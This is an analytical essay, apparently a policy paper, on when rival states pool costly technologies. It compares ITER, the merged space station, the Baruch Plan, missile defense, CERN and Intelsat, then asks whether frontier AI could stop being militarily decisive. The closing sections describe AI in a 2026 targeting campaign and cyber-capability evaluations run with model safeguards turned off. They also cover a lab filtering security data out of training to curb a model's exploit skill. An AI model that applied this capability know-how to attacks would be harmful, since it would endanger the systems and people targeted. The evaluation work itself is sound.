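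According to *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (Miller, 2024), Powell later argued that a state's concern for relative gains results from how secure it is. Grieco called Powell's 1991 model constructive but thought it left out other important reasons for that concern.

Powell's argument is the best theoretical support for the fading claim because it implies which technologies rivals should be least willing to share. A lead in a decisive technology makes using force less harmful to the side that has it or more likely to succeed, while a lead in tokamaks does neither. The argument may also explain why opponents of ITER worried so much about missile defense. Nuclear weapons meant that a war between the superpowers would devastate both, and a working defense might have reduced the damage to one of them.

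A decisive technology also weakens the usual remedy for cheating, the victim's ability to retaliate next time. Miller describes a game in which each player loses 1 point per round if both cooperate and 5 if both cheat. Over three rounds, each loses 3 points if both always cooperate and 15 if both always cheat, so patient players have a reason to cooperate. That reason is weaker if one player can eliminate the other, because there may be no next round.

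### Telling a weapon from a civilian machine

Powell's model does not distinguish between equally dangerous technologies that are easier or harder to control. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares technologies by two properties. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, based on the technology's appearance, how a country develops and deploys it, and how fast the country could convert it. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

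Both affect whether states can agree to limit a weapon. If military and civilian versions look alike, a state needs inspections to detect cheating. If the technology is in use everywhere, the inspectors will also see things that have nothing to do with the agreement, such as weaknesses in other weapons or a company's trade secrets. The combinations give four situations:

| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
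|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to an agreement, as with long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements possible if they restrict inspections, as with warships and aircraft |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Agreements possible with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear technology | A "dead zone" with almost no workable agreements, as with cyber weapons and, since 1970, space technology |

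Long-range rockets became easier to limit by agreement without becoming less dangerous. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and wanted to inspect Soviet space launch sites as well as missile bases, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for missiles and space launches. Moscow refused. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in hardened underground silos, while its space launchers had become larger and still took off from well-known sites. American officials could tell the missiles from the space launchers and stopped demanding inspections, which made it easier to agree on limits.

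Vaynman and Volpe divided the history of 24 weapons technologies into 29 periods and rated 23 of those periods as strong support for their theory. That count probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. They left out components and production methods partly because states would gain little from limiting them. But they counted the absence of any agreement on motor vehicles as strong support, even though it is hard to see why states would have wanted one.

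Their theory is about limiting weapons, and building something together creates different problems. In 1982 the CIA warned that a Soviet space station could serve as cover for military research, including on antisatellite weapons. An American living aboard would probably have noticed some of that work. A shared project can therefore make cheating easier to detect, at least inside the project. But it also makes the disclosure problem worse, because partners work together for years, while an inspector leaves after a few days. Clean interfaces limit what the partners need to show each other.

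### A worked illustration

A simple inequality can combine these ideas. It is an illustration, not an established model, and most of the numbers below are invented. A state pools if

S + G + R > w × m × L

The left side is what the state gets from pooling, and the right side is the harm it expects from what its rival learns:

- **S** is the money it saves compared with building alone.
- **G** is the value of what it learns from its partners.
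- **R** is how much the project reduces dangers from outside the partnership.
- **L** is the value of the know-how that leaks to the rival.
- **m** is the share of L that the rival can use militarily, from 0 to 1.
- **w** is how much the state fears the rival's gain.

Grieco's k is similar to w, but k applies to the whole gap between the partners' payoffs. Here only military know-how counts against the project, as Powell's argument suggests it should.

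Suppose a fusion reactor would cost one partner 100 to build alone, and building it jointly would raise the total to 170, as in the INTOR survey cited by the Office of Technology Assessment. Each of four equal partners would then pay 42.5 and save 57.5.

If G and R are zero, the state should pool only if the saving of 57.5 is more than w × L × m. When w × L is 200, m has to be below about 0.29. When w × L is 50, the state should pool even if m is 1, because the worst possible leak does 50 units of harm, which is less than the saving. The next table adds two higher values of w × L, and a project with only two partners that has the same 70 percent increase in cost.

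| w × L | Highest m with four partners (saving 57.5) | Highest m with two partners (saving 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Any | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

The survey is weak evidence for the 70 percent figure, because its respondents were forecasting the cost of a machine that nobody built. But the exact figure matters little here. If joint construction added nothing to the total cost, each of the four partners would save 75, and the highest acceptable m at w × L = 200 would rise only from 0.29 to 0.375. The result is far more sensitive to w × L, which nobody can measure.

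Now suppose that w × L is 200 and m is 0.5. The leak does 100 units of harm, so the state stays out. It would join if m fell to 0.25, as the fading claim describes. But it would also join if relations improved enough to halve w, or if the project offered at least 43 more units of savings or knowledge. A loss of military value can therefore make pooling worthwhile, but it isn't always necessary.

The fading claim is stronger in the bottom row. If a lead could decide a war, w × L might be so large that no saving on construction could outweigh it, and the partners could let almost nothing of military use leak. Even then, m and L measure only what passes through the project, not everything the technology can do. Partners can reduce both by dividing the work so that each keeps its sensitive know-how at home.

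The average m can also be low when a few parts of the know-how are sensitive. Suppose 180 of the 200 units come from plasma physics, with an m of 0.05, and 20 come from beams and microwave sources, with an m of 0.9. Sharing the physics causes 9 units of harm and sharing the equipment causes 18. A tenth of the know-how accounts for two-thirds of the harm, but the total of 27 is still well below the saving of 57.5. In the dispute over ITER, the Pentagon could have been right about the equipment and the Energy Department right about the project.

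### Why danger can favor pooling

The American decision to merge its space station with Russia's makes little sense without R, which here is the value Washington placed on keeping Russian engineers from selling missile skills to other countries. GAO's figures implied that bringing in Russia would save no money, so S was about zero or negative. Suppose that S was −10, G was 10 and R was 60, with w × L at 200 and m at 0.2. Then S + G + R would be 60 and m × w × L would be 40, so the United States should pool. Without R, the first total would be zero, and the United States should not pool.

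Russian missile skills were dangerous, but for the United States they raised only R, much as a common enemy would in Lieshout's example. They did not raise L, which covers American know-how reaching Russia, not what Russian engineers already knew. If sharing the station had required the United States to teach Russia how to build better missiles, L would have risen too. The partners largely avoided this by keeping their rockets separate. Military value can therefore count for or against a joint project, depending on who already has the know-how and where it might go next.

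Russia had to make its own calculation with different numbers. NASA's $400 million contract reduced S for the United States and increased it for Russia. A payment like this can make a project attractive to a poorer partner, as long as the richer partner gains enough from R or G to cover the payment.

### What the inequality leaves out

The saving, S, depends on what a state would otherwise have done. It is 57.5 only if the state would have spent 100 on its own machine. In 1998 the United States had no plan to build a reactor the size of ITER alone. If it would otherwise have built nothing, joining would have added 42.5 to its spending, making S −42.5. The United States could then have had good reason to leave even if m was zero.

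Agencies within a government can also weigh cooperation differently. The Energy Department would have received most of the savings and knowledge from ITER, while the Pentagon was responsible for the consequences of a leak, so their disagreement is not surprising. Domestic politics can add reasons for or against cooperation that have little to do with the rival. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, supporters of cooperation hoped that an international project would make American funding for fusion more stable. Some fusion researchers feared that politicians would instead sacrifice the domestic program to pay for it.

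Leaks can also matter commercially, and the beneficiaries may be allies. Some American analysts in the 1980s worried that ITER would benefit Japanese industry more than American industry because Japanese companies were already more involved in fusion research. The Energy Department replied that fusion had few commercial uses yet, so the United States had little to lose by sharing it. The inequality excludes this kind of loss because it covers only know-how with a military use.

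Prestige complicates the military explanation because it can be a relative gain even when the technology has no military use, as with the American and Soviet space stations of the 1980s. Every partner can take credit for a successful project, but only one country can be first, and a government racing to be first loses that position by sharing the work.

A state may also not know m. Suppose w × L is 200 and m is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The expected harm is 100, so the state refuses to pool, even though pooling would save it 57.5. If it could establish that m was 0.1, the expected harm would be 20 and it would join. Vaynman and Volpe's theory suggests that this problem is worst when military and civilian uses look alike. States could then fail to pool a technology because they cannot be sure it has lost most of its military value, even when it has.

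Finally, the inequality assumes that partners keep their promises. Powell (2004) describes how bargaining can break down even when both sides have all the relevant information, because they cannot commit to carrying out an agreement. A shared reactor has this problem because know-how can leak during the early design work, while the results arrive decades later. If the leak does 40 units of harm and the state gets its saving of 57.5 only if the project is finished, the chance of finishing must exceed about 70 percent for joining to be worthwhile.

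Treaties can improve those odds by making it expensive to leave, as ITER's does. They work less well for a decisive technology, because a state about to gain a lead that could win a war would have little reason to worry about construction costs it still owed.

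## How the claim fares in other cases

The station and ITER cannot show whether rivals would pool a militarily decisive technology, because neither project involved one. Other cases can test whether a technology must lose military value before countries will pool it, and whether that loss is enough to make them do so. Cases among allies also help separate the effect of military value from that of good relations.

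### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy, proposed a plan that would have pooled this decisive technology between rivals. An international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous step in making the bombs, from uranium mines to plutonium plants. Countries could have kept safer work, such as small research reactors.

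The two sides could not agree on who would give up what first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would dispose of its bombs only after the controls were working, and no country could veto punishment for violators. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying the bombs first. The commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition in the Security Council blocked it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

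Either sequence of steps would have left one side exposed. Baruch's plan would have had the Soviet Union open its mines and stop its bomb program while the United States still had bombs. The United States, under Gromyko's plan, would have given up its bombs before it could check that nobody else was making any. A gap of a year or two would hardly have mattered with a less dangerous technology.

The failure is still weak evidence that no such plan could work. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb, and he might not have accepted any plan that stopped it.

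### Missile defense and fusion at the same summits

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan tried to persuade Gorbachev to accept a share in American missile defenses. He cited the postwar offer as proof that the United States had not exploited its nuclear monopoly. He had also offered to share the defenses at Geneva the year before, at the summit that endorsed joint work on fusion. The two leaders discussed both technologies at the same meetings, so poor relations alone can't explain why they agreed on only one.

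According to the American record of the Geneva talks in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War* (1985), Reagan said that whichever country developed a workable missile defense would share it. He also said that Soviet scientists could visit American laboratories to check that nobody was building offensive weapons. Gorbachev replied that the United States did not share its most advanced technology even with its allies. He feared that a country with a missile defense might strike first, and that weapons in space might be able to hit targets on the ground. The Soviet Union, he said, "could never know for sure". Reagan acknowledged that the research included lasers and particle beams that could be used as weapons.

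Gorbachev would open laboratories only to verify a ban on space weapons. The CIA's *Soviet Proposals to Restrict SDI Activities*, a partly censored paper, mentions a summer 1985 report that Moscow might even accept joint missions using the American Shuttle and Soviet stations as a means of verification. The purpose of such cooperation would have been to stop a technology rather than share it. In the joint statement at the end of the summit, published by the Reagan Library, both countries promised not to seek military superiority but did not mention sharing defenses.

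At Reykjavik, Reagan offered to sign a treaty immediately. By his own account, published by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, the treaty would let Soviet observers watch the American tests. If the defenses worked, both countries would eliminate their offensive missiles, and the United States would then share the benefits. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 11 October, Gorbachev said he could not take the promise to share seriously from a country that would not give the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment or even milk factories. He said sharing high technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan answered that he would give up the project if he thought others would not get the benefits.

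The next morning Reagan praised a group of officials for their "breakthrough on nuclear fusion", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that session. He also argued that missile defense would threaten nobody if everyone had it. The talks collapsed that afternoon over where the United States could test its defenses. Reagan had again offered to share them, according to the department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for the final session, but Gorbachev did not accept.

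Gorbachev had good reason to doubt the offer, because Washington had not worked out how to fulfill it. National Security Council talking points listed finding a way to share the benefits as an unfinished task. Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, had suggested joint American and Soviet control of defenses in space, which would have been a form of pooling. An interagency group studied the idea, and the *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)* to Reagan described it as a useful starting point for developing and judging other proposals. The Pentagon was then objecting to Soviet access to microwave equipment for tokamaks, so it would probably have fought much harder against handing over missile defenses.

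Two diplomats thought Gorbachev should have tested the offer anyway. Jack Matlock, who attended the Geneva talks for the American side, said that not pressing for a written commitment was a "strategic error," according to the National Security Archive. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, thought Gorbachev had become "unreasonably fixated" on space weapons.

Military value explains much of the difference between the two outcomes. If the United States broke its promise on fusion, the Soviet Union would lose some time and money, but a broken promise on missile defense might leave it unable to retaliate. But the two offers differed in other ways too. The fusion agreement did not commit anyone to build anything, and Soviet researchers were about as advanced as American ones. Gorbachev also wanted joint fusion research, but he wanted to stop missile defenses in space rather than acquire them.

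Nobody knew whether the missile defenses would work. Gorbachev told Reagan that they did not concern him militarily, because the Soviet Union could respond differently. He was probably partly bluffing, since the next day he gave up a deal to eliminate strategic nuclear weapons rather than allow tests outside the laboratory. Velikhov, who had promoted the fusion project, said at Reykjavik that hitting targets on the ground from space would be extremely difficult. Governments can therefore find a technology too sensitive to pool because of what they fear it might become.

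The two countries discussed sharing missile defenses again after the Soviet collapse. In June 1992, at the summit where they agreed to exchange crews in orbit, Bush and Yeltsin also agreed to explore a joint system against limited missile attacks. The Clinton administration let those talks lapse, but merged the two countries' space stations in 1993. Relations and Russian poverty were the same in both cases, but the United States was less interested in sharing missile defenses because the new administration was also cutting back its own plans for them.

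### Sharing weapons against a common enemy

Allies have shared a decisive technology. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to combine their countries' work on the atomic bomb. They promised not to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or passing on information about it. About two dozen scientists from Britain's team joined the Los Alamos laboratory, where the Americans were designing the bomb.

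The American and British governments distrusted each other's motives even during the war. American officials restricted the exchange of information early in 1943, partly because they suspected Britain wanted it for its postwar nuclear industry. Churchill overcame this objection by letting the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would receive.

The arrangement broke down within a year of victory. In April 1946 President Truman refused to help Britain build its own plants, and in August he signed the Atomic Energy Act, which banned sharing nuclear weapons data with any other country. Most members of Congress didn't know about the Quebec Agreement, which was secret, but they did know that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the project in Canada, had passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, one of the scientists Britain had sent to Los Alamos,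 had done so too, but the authorities didn't discover this for several years.

The United States ended nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946 while the two countries were still on good terms, which suggests that military value discourages sharing even between friends. But among allies, a common enemy can outweigh military value. The two countries resumed cooperation in 1958, when the bomb had as much military value as before. By then Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb, so the United States had less to protect, and the launch of Sputnik had made the US government more anxious for help against the Soviet Union.

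The nearest thing to a counterexample among rivals is the secret cooperation between Germany and the Soviet Union in the 1920s. They ran a flying school at Lipetsk, a tank school near Kazan and a test site for poison gas, all on Soviet territory, where Germany could evade the limits in the Treaty of Versailles. The cooperation ended in 1933, and the two countries went to war in 1941. But in the 1920s both armies were more concerned with Poland than with each other, so the two countries do not clearly count as rivals in that period.

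### Accelerators that stayed apart

CERN, the European physics laboratory, is often cited as a model of international cooperation, but it is not an example of pooling between rivals, because its founders were not planning for war with each other. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954 to build particle accelerators that most of them could not have afforded alone. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results.

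The Soviet Union and its allies founded their own laboratory at Dubna, north of Moscow, in 1956. Physicists from the two blocs visited each other, and in 1967 CERN agreed to supply equipment for a Soviet accelerator in return for a role in its experiments. In the late 1970s the two sides' physicists discussed a "world accelerator" too expensive for any one region, but governments never built it. The rivals kept building their own accelerators even though these were expensive and had little military value, which is strong evidence against the claim that those two conditions are sufficient for rivals to build together.

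Even allies may decline to help fund an expensive physics project. The United States began the Superconducting Super Collider, an 87-kilometer accelerator ring in Texas, as a national project to restore its lead in particle physics. It asked other countries for money only after choosing the design and the site. The Energy Department counted on about $1.7 billion from abroad, but foreign governments pledged only a small part of that. Japan, the partner the department most wanted, never committed. The estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion to more than $10 billion. In June 1993, a day after voting by a margin of one to keep the space station, the House voted 280 to 150 to end the collider. Congress cancelled the project that October, after spending about $2 billion.

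Potential partners also had reason to doubt American promises. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Principles for International Large-Scale Science* describes how NASA and the European Space Agency agreed in 1979 to build one spacecraft each for a mission to the Sun's poles. When NASA's science budget fell from $757.7 million to $584.2 million, NASA cancelled its spacecraft, and Europe accused it of breaking the agreement. Congress sets budgets a year at a time, so the United States usually cannot guarantee its share of a long project, whether or not the technology has military value.

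Rivals can sustain a shared research institute if it is cheap enough. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries founded an institute near Vienna to study problems such as energy and pollution. When the US government stopped funding it for several years in the 1980s, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over the American membership and helped raise private money. The institute shows that rivals can work together on harmless subjects while relations are poor, but it did not replace any large national program.

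In the 1990s, when relations were better, Russia and the United States both contributed to CERN's next large accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. Like ExoMars, the accelerator could continue without its Russian partner.

### Intelsat and the Soviet Union

Communications satellites were valuable to businesses and armies from the start. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat, an organization to own and run a worldwide satellite system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the system alone but wanted partners for political reasons. It was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and hoped a quick success there would win it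 influence in developing countries. It also wanted to keep the telephone company AT&T from gaining a monopoly.

Votes in Intelsat depended on each member's expected use of the satellite system, which gave the United States 60.1 percent. Major decisions also needed the support of members with another 12.5 percent, so the United States had to win some European votes. In return for their investment, members got satellite service, a share of the profits and free access to the technical information. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969. A new agreement in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent, and the members privatized the organization in 2001.

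The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat. It launched its own communications satellites from 1965 and founded a rival organization, Intersputnik, in 1971, which remained small. Intelsat's original rules gave the Soviet Union little reason to join, because all the countries that joined after the founders could together hold no more than 17 percent of the votes. The system was also partly meant to defeat the Soviet Union in the contest for influence.

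Intelsat kept some military uses separate. Armed forces built their own satellite systems, and members could use Intelsat's satellites without learning to build the rockets that launched them. But ground equipment could also be sensitive. In 1972, U.S. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird objected to selling China a ground station because it could improve Chinese military communications.

Forethought concludes that the United States shared the system because it was strategically important. But the strategic benefit was influence, which grew as more countries joined. A lead in missile defense, by contrast, would have lost its value if the rival had the same defenses.

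### Scoring the cases

The table uses the military value that governments expected when they tried to cooperate, which in some cases turned out to be wrong.

| Case | Rivals or allies | Military value | Cost | Commercial value | Owner | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER, 1985–2006 | Rivals | Low, apart from some components | High | Decades away | Governments | Joint design, then construction |
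| Space station, 1993 | Rivals or former rivals | Low for modules, high for rockets | High | Low | Governments | Merged |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Rivals | Decisive | Uncertain | Uncertain | Governments | Rejected |
| Missile defense, 1985–1986 | Rivals | Possibly decisive | Very high | Low | Governments | Never shared |
| Quebec Agreement, 1943 | Allies | Decisive | High | Uncertain, but disputed | Governments | Shared, then stopped in 1946 |
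| CERN, 1954 | Mostly allies | Low | High for one country | Low | Governments | Built jointly, without the Soviet bloc |
| Super Collider, 1987–1993 | Mostly allies | Low | High | Low | US government | Too few partners; cancelled |
| Intelsat, 1964 | Allies; Soviet Union outside | Moderate | High | High and soon | Governments and companies | Built jointly; Soviet rival system |

The claim that fading is necessary for rivals to pool a technology holds if it concerns only the shared object. The table shows no case of rivals pooling a decisive technology, but it includes only two attempts, and neither government had a workable plan for the transition. Whether the broad version holds still depends on whether Russia counted as a rival in 1993. The claim that fading is sufficient fails because rivals kept their large accelerators separate.

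### Cost, profit, collapse and ownership

High cost is the strongest rival explanation for ITER and the station, since both were hard to pay for alone. But although high cost gives governments a reason to look for partners, it did not bring enough of them to the Super Collider, and it doesn't make a dangerous technology safe to share. Missile defense would have cost far more than ITER or the station. At Geneva, Gorbachev repeated a Soviet scientist's estimate of $600 billion to $1 trillion, and he still did not want to share the technology.

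A distant commercial payoff may also have helped ITER, though two other cases weaken this explanation. In 1985 the White House expected practical fusion energy in the middle or late twenty-first century, so companies had few profits to compete for. But accelerators had even less commercial value, and the two blocs still kept their programs separate. Intelsat expected profits within a few years, and allies joined anyway.

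Some evidence suggests that former rivals can share a profitable technology too. In 1995 Boeing, the Russian company Energia and firms from Ukraine and Norway founded Sea Launch, which sold satellite launches from a platform in the Pacific. Its rocket came from a Ukrainian bureau that had designed Soviet missiles. The partners built their parts separately and the US government monitored what they exchanged, but Boeing still paid $10 million in 1998 to settle accusations that it had broken export rules. Russia was then on good terms with the United States, so the venture doesn't show what hostile states would do.

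The Soviet collapse clearly mattered for the station, but it can't explain why the Soviet Union joined the ITER design work in the 1980s. It also wasn't enough to produce a joint missile defense after 1992.

State ownership explains little about which projects succeeded, because governments also owned the ones that failed. Private companies ran Sea Launch, and a private American company managed Intelsat at first. But governments controlled nearly all the other programs, so these cases offer little guidance on what happens when private companies own a decisive technology and must agree to share it.

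We can't tell from ITER and the station which explanation is right, because both were expensive, far from making a profit, owned by governments and of little direct military use. If all four conditions helped, two successes aren't enough to identify which was essential. The projects are also not fully independent, because the same two governments were central to both and the Soviet collapse made both easier to build. And they are in this comparison because they succeeded, so any feature they share may look more important than it is.

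Missile defense and the Quebec Agreement are the most useful additional cases, the first because it holds the leaders and their relations constant, and the second because it shows allies restricting a decisive technology. Both support the view that military value is an independent obstacle to cooperation. The accelerators point to politics and money instead, since the rivals stayed apart even though the technology had little military value.

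### How military value fell

Fusion research and space stations lost military value in three ways:

- Governments met the military need by other means, using fission reactors instead of fusion and uncrewed satellites instead of crews.
- The technology disappointed its military sponsors, as the early fusion experiments and the Almaz stations did.
- The dangerous part became separate from the civilian part, as inertial confinement did from magnetic confinement and rockets did from station modules.

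These changes often happened together. Magnetic fusion went through all three, so it is a poor guide to whether one would have been enough. Separation is the least complete of the three because it leaves the dangerous technology in place and protects the partners only as long as the boundary holds. Disappointment can also be temporary, and a government that expects a breakthrough may keep a technology secret long after disappointing early results, as Gorbachev's fear of unproven defenses suggests.

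In each of these cases, governments found something that worked better and could then share the technology they no longer needed for war. None of the changes came from an agreement to make a technology less important. Nothing replaced the atomic bomb in this way. Its spread to other countries ended the American monopoly, but the bomb remained decisive, and the United States and the Soviet Union never built one together.

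## Whether frontier AI could stop being militarily decisive

Fusion reactors never made material for a bomb, and crews in orbit were worse at spying than uncrewed satellites, so governments lost little when they stopped treating fusion and crewed spaceflight as military technologies. Frontier AI is harder to give up for military use because armed forces have already used it in a war.

### AI in the campaign against Iran

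On 28 February 2026 the United States began an air and missile campaign against Iran. It relied on the Maven Smart System to choose targets. Maven is software from the data company Palantir that combines information from many sources, and it included Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven identified the most important targets and helped select the weapons. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) concluded in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that AI is now "at the heart of American warfighting".

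American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck before Maven, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS. After 38 days the total had passed 13,000. Admiral Brad Cooper said AI tools could do in seconds what used to take hours or days, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. He added that humans would always make the final decision to shoot.

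Counting targets measures effort rather than success. On the first day, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, mostly students, and American investigators reportedly determined that the United States was responsible. Their reported finding doesn't establish whether AI helped choose the target.

The Pentagon was cutting ties with Anthropic at the time, after a dispute over how it could use the company's technology. It might still find Claude difficult to give up, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in The News International as *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). By September, more than 100,000 military personnel were using Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). It had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything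 app*). Another tool, which uses AI agents, should eventually offer commanders new targets "within seconds" (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*).

### Hacking and code-breaking

Governments also test how well AI models can attack computers. In July 2026, British and American officials compared Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, with the best American models (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

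One test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's computer. The best American models achieved it on about 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. In the other test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best American models completed 28.5 steps on average, and Kimi K3 completed 17. No one was defending the network, so a real one would be harder to attack. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so their scores reflect what the companies or their government could do with them, rather than what an ordinary customer could.

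On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that attackers can't solve in a useful time, and a mathematical weakness may give them a shortcut. The companies didn't name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

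Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and spies on foreign ones, had called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). On the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. The two statements are compatible if the danger is mainly to secrets that must stay secret for years.

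A country that could read or forge its enemy's orders would have a large advantage in a war. Nobody outside a small group knows whether these weaknesses would allow that, or how much an attack would cost. Armed forces may also use algorithms that the discovery does not affect.

### Useful, but decisive?

All this shows that frontier AI is militarily useful, but the Iran campaign is poor evidence that a lead in frontier AI is decisive. The United States was already far stronger than Iran, so it could have hit the same targets without AI, though more slowly.

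*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, gives some reason to doubt that AI is militarily decisive. According to RUSI, AI was already integral to targeting in the American, Chinese, Russian, Ukrainian and British armed forces, and what was new in Iran was the scale and pace. If that is right, AI has so far improved a process that all these forces share. Russia and Ukraine both use AI for targeting, and neither has won quickly because of it. But most of that experience is with narrower systems than the models of late 2026.

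Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect AI to surpass human experts at all intellectual work, perhaps within a few years, and warn that this could upset the balance of power. But they list turning a lead in AI into a decisive advantage among the challenges a country would face. The country would have to use its better model to produce better weapons, plans or intelligence before the enemy adapted.

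Frontier AI has therefore not yet proved decisive in any war, but governments have to plan for the models of the next few years, just as Gorbachev had to consider missile defenses that nobody had built yet. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called cooperation between the AI companies and the government essential to national security. Governments could safely pool AI only if they stopped expecting a lead in it to be decisive.

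### Meeting the military need another way

Another technology could make frontier AI unnecessary, as fission reactors did with fusion, only if it met the same military needs more cheaply or reliably. At present, AI is replacing older systems, as Maven's absorption of some of them shows.

Older or smaller AI models are the most likely substitute for frontier models. The Pentagon first tried to bring AI into its work nearly a decade ago, and much of what it wants therefore doesn't require the newest model. If last year's models were good enough for sorting images and drafting target lists, a lead in this year's models would matter less.

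However, this works only for tasks that older models can already do. The best models fully exploited about half of the Chrome flaws, but Kimi K3 could not fully exploit any, so a slightly weaker model may not be a substitute for an attacker who needs to break into a system.

Nuclear weapons might also make an advantage in AI less important. A country that can destroy its attacker may be safe from conquest however good the attacker's AI is. This assumes that AI can't help the attacker find those weapons or disable the systems that control them. Neither government could be sure of that, so each would have good reason to keep its AI research secret.

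### If progress leveled off

Early fusion experiments disappointed their military sponsors. AI could do the same if new models stopped improving much, since the leading country would then gain little from staying ahead.

Much of the progress so far has come from using more computing power. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 10,000 times as much computing power as it used for GPT-2. He writes that another increase of that size is possible by 2030 but would take tens of millions of advanced chips and about 5 gigawatts of electricity. A shortage of electricity or money could stop the growth before then.

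But Moonshot has since shown that hacking ability can rise quickly without a new underlying model. It made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 much more post-training, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. The score on Moonshot's hacking test rose from 33.3 percent to as much as 90.5 percent in about three months. So even if models could not get any larger, their military usefulness might keep growing for years. A plateau in AI would also leave armed forces with the systems they already have, whereas fusion's early failures gave them nothing to use.

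### Taking the hacking out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Magnetic confinement became safe to share partly because the work closest to bombs used different machines. But a single AI model can write a shop's website, read intercepted messages and break into a network. Separating the dangerous abilities would mean removing them from the model while keeping the rest.

Moonshot tried to curb the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it in October 2026. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify the files that make it work. Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

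According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the model's training exercises. It removed both but kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, giving it the source code, a short hint and three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution.

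| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security data | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another Chinese open model | 85.7% |

The figures for Kimi K3 and the DeepSeek model come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but took away only about a sixth of the 57 points the model would otherwise have gained over Kimi K3. Someone with more than three attempts would probably notice the loss even less.

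General coding ability remained high. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the released model scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. One would expect this if hacking is mostly ordinary programming skill applied to someone else's software, because a model that can analyze how a program works can often find how it would break.

Moonshot wanted only to stay behind the leading models, not to produce a harmless one, so a lab that tried harder might remove more. There is also some evidence that general ability and skill at exploits can separate, since Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives one possible explanation: Moonshot trained the model on answers from Claude, as an American official has accused it of doing. Anthropic's filters block advanced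 hacking requests, so those answers would have contained little about attacks. If so, the separation lasted about three months.

Even if a lab filtered security data out of training perfectly, an army that downloaded the model could train it further on such data. Filtering would also address only hacking, which is just one military use. To stop a model from helping with intelligence analysis or war planning, a lab would have to make it worse at reading and reasoning. It would also have to make the model worse at mathematics to stop it from finding weaknesses in encryption.

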